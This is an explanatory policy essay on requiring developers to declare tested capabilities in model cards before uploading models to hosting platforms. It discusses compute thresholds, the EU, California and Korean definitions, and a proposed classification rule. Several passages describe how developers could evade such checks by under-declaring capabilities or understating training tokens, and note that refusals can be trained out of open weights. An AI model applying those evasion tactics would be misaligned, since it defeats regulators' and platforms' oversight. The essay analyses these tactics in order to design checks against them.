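# Model cards and capability self-assessment at upload as a way to regulate hosted generative AI models

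## Model hosting platforms, model cards and the idea of declaring capabilities at upload

A model hosting platform is a website that stores machine-learning models uploaded by other people and offers them for download or use. The largest general-purpose one is Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016. GitHub, which hosts all kinds of software, also hosts models, and Civitai specialises in image generators. Anyone can open an account and publish a generative model, one that produces text, images, sound or video. A few of these models may warrant extra rules, but a regulator has to find them first. One method is to require developers to test each model before it goes online and declare its capabilities in the model card, the document that accompanies it. Another is an independent audit, in which someone who neither built the model nor answers to its developer tests it.

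Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe an early case in which a platform had neither available. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, took the freely available language model GPT-J and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board. He ran the resulting chatbot on the same board, where it posted over 30,000 times before he shut it off. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in a demo on the page. A graduate student ran the demo four times on harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

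Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but that the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. Staff then looked for a licence or access gate that would limit the model to research, found none, and blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

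Kilcher had made the model's character plain through its name and the video. But the platform had no rule for judging the model and no measurements of its behaviour. Its only evidence came from strangers who experimented with the model after publication. A similar model with a bland name and a thin description would have been much harder to spot.

### What an upload contains, and why a model is harder to judge than a video

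A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do to the input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs, and the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and modify it. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most "open" models are not fully open-source, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Outsiders can therefore test such a model freely, but they can learn how it was made only from the developer.

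A model uploaded to Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history. The repository holds the model's weights, the technical files needed to load them, and a text file that serves as the model card. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises a separate repository for each variant of a model. When everything is ready, the uploader makes the repository public. The uploader can also gate the model, requiring people to meet stated conditions before downloading it. The checklist calls gating important for models with "dual-use concerns", meaning models that can serve harmful ends as well as useful ones, but leaves the decision to the uploader.

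The uploader may not be the original developer. Many uploads are derivative models, made by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data), merging several models, compressing one, or attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights). According to Gorwa and Veale, the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023 included a Facebook speech-recognition model that a Brazilian PhD student had fine-tuned.

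A platform can usually tell what is wrong with a harmful video by watching it. Models are harder to assess for two reasons. First, they can contain content that isn't visible in the file. A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them on request, and researchers have shown that GPT-J, the base of GPT-4chan, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also reconstruct things that never appeared in that form, such as a person's voice speaking new words or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. Second, as GPT-4chan's defender argued, a model is a tool, so a researcher can use it to study hate speech while someone else uses the same weights to produce it in bulk.

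Gorwa and Veale set out three grounds on which a platform could judge a tool. It can consider the use the developer intended, which the model card or title may reveal. It can act once it learns of actual misuse. Or it can consider potential use, meaning what people are likely to do with the model given its capabilities. In law these correspond roughly to intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest for a platform to check; the other two require foresight, monitoring or scientific judgement that small firms rarely have. Hugging Face's 2023 content policy relied mainly on the first two. Its list of restricted material included content "created for" certain ends and content that harms others, and staff undertook to consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how it had been used. Capability declarations would provide evidence of potential use, and the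 developer would have to produce it.

Civitai already had a limited form of declaration at upload in late 2023. Uploaders could tag a model as representing a real person or a minor, which triggered review by a human moderator. Models without the tag apparently did not get this review. Gorwa and Veale think it unlikely that anyone trying to make synthetic child abuse imagery would volunteer for moderation. The example is narrow because the tag records a subject rather than a test result, but any declaration that nobody checks would have the same weakness.

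Timing matters more for model weights than for most content, because removing a model from a platform does not delete the copies people have already made. A check before publication is therefore the last one that can keep a model from spreading at all. When Civitai tightened its rules on real people, one user reported spending an hour downloading all the celebrity models they had liked, in case the site took them down. Meta at first restricted its LLaMA language model to researchers, but it soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator.

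### The model card as its inventors designed it

Model cards predate the problem of sorting generative models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on some groups of people than on others. Buyers had no way to learn this beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues wanted trained models to come with a one- or two-page document similar to the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish to show how a part performs under different conditions.

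The card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections. The first, model details, identifies the developer, date, version, type and licence. The second covers intended uses and users, and out-of-scope uses. The factors section lists the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary, and the metrics section explains the choice of measures. The next two sections describe the evaluation data and the training data, though Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. The quantitative analyses give results by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and gender together. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats. The two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

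Each of those models does one thing, so its performance can be tested by measuring how often it does that correctly. A general-purpose text generator has no single task, and a list of what it can do could go on indefinitely. This difference affects how misuse is treated. For Mitchell and colleagues, an out-of-scope use was mainly one where the model would fail, and one of their sample warnings reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* similarly describes misuse as using the model "in a way it will not work for". A regulator looking for high-impact models, those whose capabilities, reach or likely uses place them in a class with extra duties, is concerned instead with harmful uses for which the model works well.

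The card was meant to inform people choosing or affected by a model. Policymakers and regulators were among the intended readers, but the card sets no thresholds, does not sort models into classes and does not make anyone responsible for checking it. Mitchell and colleagues said that developers could adapt the sections and need not reveal proprietary techniques. As *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes, they also acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it.

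That weakness was tolerable in a voluntary document. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to fill in cards because informed users could better choose the right model, which gives developers some reason to be thorough. Once a high score brings legal duties, developers benefit from reporting a low one. This incentive is weaker for mathematics and coding, where developers still like to advertise good results. It is probably strongest for abilities that attract a lot of scrutiny but no customers, such as help with weapons.

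In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace argue that existing cards serve engineers and may be largely inscrutable to everyone else. They propose a plain-language version for officials, based on a template from NIST, the US standards agency. In one of their examples, a model trained on data from the LAION image collections had over a million downloads on Hugging Face in September 2024. Its card warned of "disturbing content" but did not mention that a study the year before had found child sexual abuse material in a LAION dataset. Like existing cards, the policy card would describe models without classifying them. It would remain voluntary, though a federal agency could require one from its suppliers.

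Models come with several other documents that people often confuse with the model card. Chae and colleagues distinguish three documents by function. A model card provides information about the model, an acceptable use policy sets norms by listing what the developer does not want people to do with it, and a licence gives legally binding permission to use, alter and pass it on, sometimes on conditions. These documents can contradict each other. For example, Alibaba releases its Qwen models mostly under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants broad rights, but a separate usage policy, which the model cards do not refer to, restricts what people may do. Chae and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce such a policy unless the licence incorporates it.

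A system card is a longer report on a whole product, covering the model and the filters, instructions and tools around it. Someone who downloads only the weights gets none of these additions, so the safeguards described in a system card may be absent from the hosted copy. Licences and use policies apply to downstream users and take effect after release. Gorwa and Veale observe that they do nothing to regulate the upload of a base model.

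### What Hugging Face asks for

Hugging Face, where Mitchell later went to work, built model cards into its site. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the card as a file named README.md. The file has a header in YAML, a format of labelled entries that software can read, followed by free text for people. The site uses the header to filter searches, link related models and set up demos.

Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and encourages uploaders to complete as many sections as they can. Every header field for models is optional in the January 2025 version of *Repository Cards*, the reference for Hugging Face's programming library. The library validates a card before sending it to the site, but a correctly formatted header with a false entry would presumably pass.

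| Part of the card | Status | What the site does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task the model performs | Recommended; the site can infer it for some models | Chooses the demo and the programming interface, filters searches |
| Software library | Recommended | Supplies code for running the model |
| Licence | Recommended | Displays it, filters searches |
| Base model | Recommended for derivative models | Links the model to its parent and infers the relationship |
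| Training datasets | Recommended | Links to them, filters searches |
| "Not for all audiences" tag | Optional | Puts a click-through warning before the card |
| Benchmark scores | Optional | Displays them on the model page and on leaderboards |
| Limitations and biases | Recommended | Displays the text |
| Societal impact assessment | Optional | Displays the text |

The model card entries that the site's features use mostly help people find and run a model, so uploaders have a practical reason to get them right. The societal impact assessment is the part closest to a regulator's interest, but no site feature depends on it. Hugging Face suggests that developers use the assessment to report whether they have tested for risks to children, non-consensual intimate imagery and violence, but its suggested questions do not cover cyberattacks or biological weapons.

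Benchmark scores are the site's closest equivalent to a capability declaration. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science problems. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a feature, still under development, that requires only three entries for each score: the benchmark, the task within it and the value. Details of the test set-up are optional. Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model, and the page marks it as coming from the community. A "verified" badge appears if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The badge is evidence that a particular run took place, but it is weaker evidence of the most the model can do, which depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out its best performance through prompts, tools or further training.

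### The proposal

A capability declaration would make some of these optional entries mandatory for publication. Before making the repository public, the developer would run a prescribed set of tests, the capability self-assessment, and enter the results in the card's header. The platform's software would compare the results with a preset threshold. Most uploads would fall below the threshold and go online immediately. A model above the threshold would count as high-impact, and its developer would have further duties.

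The case for asking developers to declare capabilities at upload rests largely on the number of models. Hugging Face hosted about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026), a summary of the company's own mid-year analysis, gives a public total of 2.96 million. When the site was far smaller, Gorwa and Veale concluded that platforms cannot examine every model for every harm, and they saw little evidence that serious analysis could easily be automated. They suggested standard "evidence packs" that outsiders could use to report a dangerous model, but such reports arrive after release, when copies may already be circulating. The developer has the model running before release and knows how it was trained.

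Use of the site is also very uneven. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. If every model had to undergo a full audit, most of the effort would go to models that hardly anybody uses. But download counts start at zero, so nobody can observe a model's reach at upload, although its capabilities can already be tested.

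Any duty at upload works only on platforms that enforce it, and Gorwa and Veale describe a peer-to-peer alternative, Shoggoth, whose makers designed it to resist moderation. Such a duty also creates work for hobbyists and students, whose uploads are the least likely to matter.

Whether the mechanism is worth that burden depends on whether declarations can identify high-impact models and whether they deserve as much trust as independent audits. Even if every developer answers honestly, identifying these models depends on whether the tests measure the abilities that make a model high-impact and whether the results still hold after others modify the model. Developers may under-declare, reporting less capability than a model has, to avoid the extra duties. But neglect and weak testing produce the same low figure in the card, and a platform that sees only the figure cannot tell the cause.

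## What makes a model high-impact

A declaration at upload can identify the models that warrant extra duties only if it records facts that distinguish them from the rest. Lawmakers have tried four kinds of fact: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), measured capability (how well the model performs on tests), reach (how many people or firms use it), and intended use (the purpose for which the developer offers it). At upload, a developer can state the compute and intended use, can determine the capability with some effort, and can only guess the reach.

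### The definitions in three laws

The EU's AI Act has a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools ...". The European Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

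High-impact capabilities are ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so whether a model has them depends on what other models can do. The definition contains no number, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, judged by the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept the capability test.

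When the Commission decides a case itself, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens, the word fragments that text models process
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type
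- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses only training compute to distinguish "frontier models" from other foundation models. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification by the developer.

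SB 53 then sorts developers by revenue. It places the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised this figure from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. High compute thresholds are common in US bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models.

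South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses "high-impact AI" in a different sense. As enacted, the term covers AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of pupils. A separate provision sets safety duties for systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold fixed by decree.

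Whether a model is "high-impact" can therefore depend on which law applies. A small model that ranks job applicants could qualify under Korean law but fall far short of the EU's capability test. A leading text generator could meet the EU test but not qualify under Korean law if its Korean users only write advertisements with it. A model card would have to record the model's capabilities and uses, not just whether it is "high-impact", so that each law's definition can be applied.

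### How to calculate training compute

For a text model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Training also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

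A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the EU's figure and about 6% of California's.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula counts only the active parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters that activates 32 billion per token, the same data gives:

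6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP

At two bytes per parameter, this model's files take up two terabytes, while the dense model's take up 140 gigabytes. This model is about fourteen times as large, but training it took less than half as much compute.

The same arithmetic applies to real uploads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon Ergo as the leading US open-weight model, and its listing gives 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active. The table assumes 15 trillion training tokens for all three models, a figure that is only illustrative for Ergo.

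| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Compute on 15 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense example | 70 billion | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 24 trillion |
| Mixture-of-experts example | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 30 trillion |

A hosting platform can check only part of this calculation. It can find the total number of parameters, and usually the number active per token, in the uploaded files, and use them to work out the last column. Outsiders cannot count how many tokens the developer used, so a developer who wants to stay below a compute threshold has to misstate only that number.

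The formula also leaves out compute used after the initial training run, such as in reinforcement learning, where a model may generate many attempts at each problem. SB 53 includes this compute, so a developer who multiplies parameters by the tokens of the first training run will report too little.

### Why size, compute and capability rank models differently

File size depends on how many parameters a model stores. Compute depends on how many of those parameters are used for each token and how much data the model is trained on. Capability depends on both, but also on the quality of the data, the training method and any changes the developer makes after the initial training. A small model can also be trained on the answers of a large one, and the formula ignores the compute used to train the large model.

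Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI show that these measures can change independently. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the earlier Kimi K3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base with substantially more reinforcement learning, so its compute rose while its size barely changed. Moonshot reported gains on many benchmarks. The company also measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. A single score for general capability would reflect the benchmark gains but not this reduction.

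Conversely, a developer could train a mediocre general model intensively on one dangerous skill, and its average score might barely change.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

SB 53 lists useful criteria for a good definition. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

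Training compute is a useful measure because developers plan it before training starts, and it is a single number that does not depend on a choice of test questions. A model's poor performance on a test cannot lower it. Compute is harder to verify. Outsiders can sometimes estimate it from a company's hardware or spending, but they usually have neither figure for an anonymous account on a hosting platform.

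A compute threshold also exempts almost everyone. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26. Students and hobbyists would not do this by accident. The rule appeals to a platform with millions of uploads because it dismisses nearly all of them without a test.

The main objection to the threshold is that it becomes a worse indicator of capability as training methods improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps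 the most important resource" for AI research.

backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes the training after the initial run. California's SB 53 also counts that training, so some of the world's most capable models apparently fall outside its definition of a frontier model even when all their training is included. They may still exceed the EU's lower threshold, but an upper bound of 10^26 is not enough to tell. The EU can classify a model by its capabilities even if the compute presumption does not apply.

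People disagree about how much this weakens compute thresholds. In a post, backslashN writes that the news is bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous training could become feasible on unmonitored hardware. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also makes a rough calculation that if a model originally needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more.

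Nesov's figures are guesses, but they show how compute can remain necessary for the most capable models even as any fixed threshold becomes less reliable. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would catch Nesov's original model and miss an equally capable one trained later with less compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would help, but it would also catch both of the worked examples above, whether or not either had remarkable capabilities.

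Compute is therefore best used to include models in the high-impact class, not to exclude those with low figures. The EU's design comes close to this, and the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027.

California may also move away from relying on a single threshold. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, together with independent safety testing. These standards would cover developers well behind the frontier, but platforms would still need a way to decide which uploads to examine first.

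Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a text model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that leading laboratories use it to set common limits on their progress. Better methods lower it, as does extra compute. But as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. If K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same pretrained base, they have the same pretraining loss despite their different scores, and a loss threshold at upload would not detect Moonshot's improvement.

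### Measured capability and a moving frontier

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does. They identify capable models that were trained efficiently enough to fall below a compute threshold, and they exclude models that used a lot of compute but perform poorly. However, someone still has to choose which abilities to test and what score counts as high. The EU compares a model with the most advanced models but doesn't specify the abilities or the score.

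Comparing a model with the best models also gives a result that changes over time. Raschka compared open-weight and proprietary models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts scores from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed.

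On that day Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, while the open-weight models Kimi and Amazon Ergo scored 337 and 323. If high-impact meant matching the best model, neither open-weight model would qualify. If it meant scoring at least 90% of the leader's score, the threshold would be about 331, so Kimi would qualify and Ergo would not. A new leader at 375 would raise the threshold to 337.5 and disqualify Kimi, even though anyone with a copy of it could still do everything they could do the day before.

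This is a serious defect for open-weight models, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities and on society's defences, not on how it ranks against other models. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that additional legislation may then be needed.

A fixed score would avoid this problem, but more models would reach it over time. The downloadable model Ergo scored at a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release. A threshold set at that level to isolate one exceptional model would therefore have also covered Ergo within six months. This is the right result if that level is dangerous. If the threshold was only meant to identify the current leader, it would soon cover models that nobody meant to regulate.

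The research group Epoch AI finds a similar gap with a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two.

These scores are too uncertain for fine distinctions. In the same data, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly 7 points wide, almost as large as the average gap between open and closed models. If a threshold fell inside it, people could reasonably dispute the model's classification.

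*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure gives AI capability a scale with equal units, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A one-point gain may represent a large improvement on one part of the scale and a trivial one on another. This matters less for a fixed threshold, which only requires the measure to rank models roughly correctly, than for rules such as "within 10 points of the frontier" or "90% of the leading score", which assume that distances on the scale are meaningful.

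Even ranking the most capable models is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A law that names a particular benchmark would have to be amended often to replace it, regardless of how developers run the test.

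### Reach and intended use

A criterion based on reach covers widely used models even if their capabilities are unremarkable. An undetected flaw in a popular speech-recognition model could affect many people, even though the model can only transcribe. Annex XIII's count of registered business users suits online services, where customers have accounts, but it can miss people who download the weights, since they can run them privately and pass on copies. Download counts are a poor substitute because one firm's software may download the same file repeatedly, while another firm may serve its whole staff from a single copy.

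Measuring reach also misses harms that require only one user. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One route it lists is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with 20 downloads could provide that help. The revenue criterion is easy to check before release, but it measures the developer's resources, and a small organisation can publish a popular model for free.

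The intended-use criterion covers modest models in sensitive settings, such as South Korea's examples of hiring and loan decisions. It works best when somebody has already built the model into a particular system. On a hosting platform, the same weights may later sort job applications at one company and write game dialogue at another, and the uploader may not know about either use. A "for research only" label may honestly describe what the uploader wants, but it does not restrict what the model can do.

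### Small image generators that miss every general threshold

Image generators can cause serious harm while scoring low on all the general criteria. Someone can attach a small adapter to a freely available image model and train it on photographs of a real person. The adapted model may then produce convincing sexual images of that person without their consent. This requires no ability to reason, write code or plan, and a few users can do lasting damage to the victim.

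Training compute would not identify this model as high-impact. A base image model that trained for a month on 100 of the chips described above would have used about 10^23 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's, and the adapter adds very little. The model also would not match the most advanced general-purpose models. It might have only a handful of downloads, and its card could describe the intended use as "portraits".

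SB 53 would be a poor fit even without its compute threshold. An image-only generator may not have the required generality of output, and it harms people in many separate incidents, unlike the catastrophic events in the statute. Annex XIII directs the Commission to consider the state of the art for each type of output, which could cover an exceptionally powerful image model. An abusive adapter for an older model would still not qualify, because its capabilities are not advanced.

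The EU has addressed part of this problem by prohibiting a use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. At upload, a platform can do the equivalent by asking directly whether the model can generate sexual images of identifiable people and whether its training data included photographs of them. Civitai's tag for models of real people was a simple version of this. A platform can ask these questions about every image model, however small, but a truthful "no" from the base model's developer does not cover an adapter that someone else uploads a week later.

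## How a capability declaration at upload would work

This procedure combines parts of several published proposals, none of which covers every step. The developer identifies themselves, describes the model, answers questions about dangerous abilities, attaches test results and signs the declaration. Software checks the declaration and assigns the model to a class. Depending on the class, the platform publishes the model, restricts access to it, holds it or refers it to an authority. The developer updates the declaration when the model changes.

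### What the developer enters

A platform first needs to know who is responsible for an upload. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries, government databases where developers would have to enter their most powerful models before public release. Only a legal entity could register a model, and it would give its business name, registration or tax number, address and emergency contact details. A hosting platform would also have to accept individuals, such as students, who have no company number. It could perhaps verify their identity privately and display only a username.

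The developer then describes the model. The registry proposal includes total and active parameters, training compute, the amount and origin of the training data, and modalities (the types of input and output, such as text or images). Chae and colleagues' safety card, a mostly tick-box template for open-weight models, has more detailed fields for a model's ancestry. Developers name the base model and its version, and state whether they merged models, continued the training or altered the architecture. They also tick one of three bands for training compute: below 10^25 FLOP, from 10^25 up to 10^26, or 10^26 and above.

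The safety card also covers models that influenced the new one without contributing weights. A developer may have used another model to write training examples, supply answers for the new model to imitate, or grade outputs. Chae and colleagues call the lack of this information a "hidden heritage" problem. The information is useful for classification because a small model trained with another model's help may be more capable than its own training compute suggests.

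But the safety card isn't a capability declaration. Chae and colleagues deliberately put heritage ahead of capability and make benchmark scores optional. Their fields for harmful requests mainly record refusals, with the sample entry "Refuses 95% of direct requests". A refusal rate measures how often a model withholds help, not whether it could help. Anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away, and the template has a box for developers who have confirmed this by testing. A capability declaration would need separate fields for what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

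Trigger questions identify models that need closer attention. McKernon and colleagues would require registration for models that reach 10^26 FLOP, 10^14 training tokens or 10^12 active parameters, figures they chose to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. They set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models with a high-risk speciality, meaning those trained primarily on data about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, cyberattacks, or autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself and acquiring resources without human help), or those that demonstrably make such things easier. The lower figure comes from a US executive order, which applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

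Those questions don't cover the harms that models with modest capabilities can cause. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, covers some of them in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Its questions include whether a model can generate content that people find hard to distinguish from reality, and whether it could make impersonation or disinformation easier.

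McKernon and colleagues would have developers share test results but would not require any particular test, because they considered the science of testing too immature in 2024. Developers would share only the results of tests they had chosen to run. This works for a registry that aims to inform governments, but it is a poor basis for classifying models, since a developer who ran no tests would have no results to share. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommends that the federal government define which dual-use models need testing before their weights become widely available.

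A score also needs an account of how the developer obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with a three-page template. The standard draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and is meant to help outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess the rigour of the tests. A platform could attach a report that follows this standard to the score in the card's header.

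Finally, someone would sign the declaration. Anthropic's transparency proposal would have each large AI company name an officer responsible for its safety framework and confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it had put the framework into practice. A hosting platform could similarly have a named person confirm the answers. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographic signing of model cards as future work. A digital signature would reveal any later change to the card, but it would not show whether the original answers were true.

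### How software checks the form

*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that shows how software could process such a form. The system is meant to predict whether an AI project complies with the EU's AI Act when its parts come from different suppliers. The supplier of a dataset fills in a data card, the supplier of a model fills in a model card, and the provider (the developer of the overall project) fills in a project card.

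Each card lists attributes and their values, which are preferably limited to whole numbers or a fixed set of options such as yes or no. Marino and colleagues wrote the templates in YAML so that developers could add them to the header of a Hugging Face model card. An algorithm reads all the cards together. It uses facts in the project card, such as whether the project is a general-purpose model, to determine which legal requirements apply. It then uses if-then statements to compare the entries with those requirements and produce a prediction.

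The attraction of a capability declaration is that it would cost less than reviewing every model by hand. Marino and colleagues cite an official EU estimate that reviewing the documents for one safety-related AI system takes one to two and a half days and costs €3,000 to €7,500. Even at the lower price, reviewing Hugging Face's 2.96 million public models by hand would cost about €8.9 billion.

A platform could use the same design with different rules. Software would look for blank fields, check the declared number of parameters against the uploaded files, and compare related entries. Suppose a developer declares a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 25 trillion training tokens and less than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The usual formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so at least one entry is wrong or needs explaining. A developer who understates both tokens and compute would pass this check.

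The predictions may not be reliable. Marino and colleagues left tests of the system's accuracy, speed and cost to future work, along with tools for verifying the entries. Two years later, in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) wrote that researchers had still not specified how such algorithms should behave or how to benchmark them. They proposed design goals and a test dataset. According to *PASTA* (2026), Compliance Cards are built around EU law, and practitioners lack an accessible document for checking a system against several policies at once. A hosting platform with users in many countries would need such a document because legal definitions of a high-impact model differ.

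### Assigning a class

The Partnership on AI sorts models by capability and by type of release. Its three capability types are specialised narrow-purpose models, such as music generators; advanced narrow and general-purpose models, such as voice imitators and chatbots; and "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models. The four release types are open access to the weights, restricted access through a hosted service, closed development and research release. It recommends a set of practices for each combination. An expanded version, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), also addresses hosting services and people who adapt existing models.

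Most uploads to a hosting platform are open releases, so capability has to do most of the sorting. The guidance also has a useful principle for doubtful cases: developers should choose the higher capability type. A decision rule for uploads could then be:

1. If a required entry or test is missing, or entries contradict each other or the uploaded files, return the form to the developer.
2. If training compute is at least 10^25 FLOP, or a general capability score reaches the set threshold, or compute is at least 10^23 FLOP and the model has a high-risk speciality, classify the model as high-impact and restrict access until the developer meets the extra duties.
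3. If a test for weapons, cyberattack or autonomous-replication abilities reaches its danger threshold, classify the model as high-impact, hold it and refer it to the authority.
4. If the developer trained the model to depict a real person, or it can generate sexual images of one, hold it for a human moderator.
5. If none of these conditions applies, publish the model.

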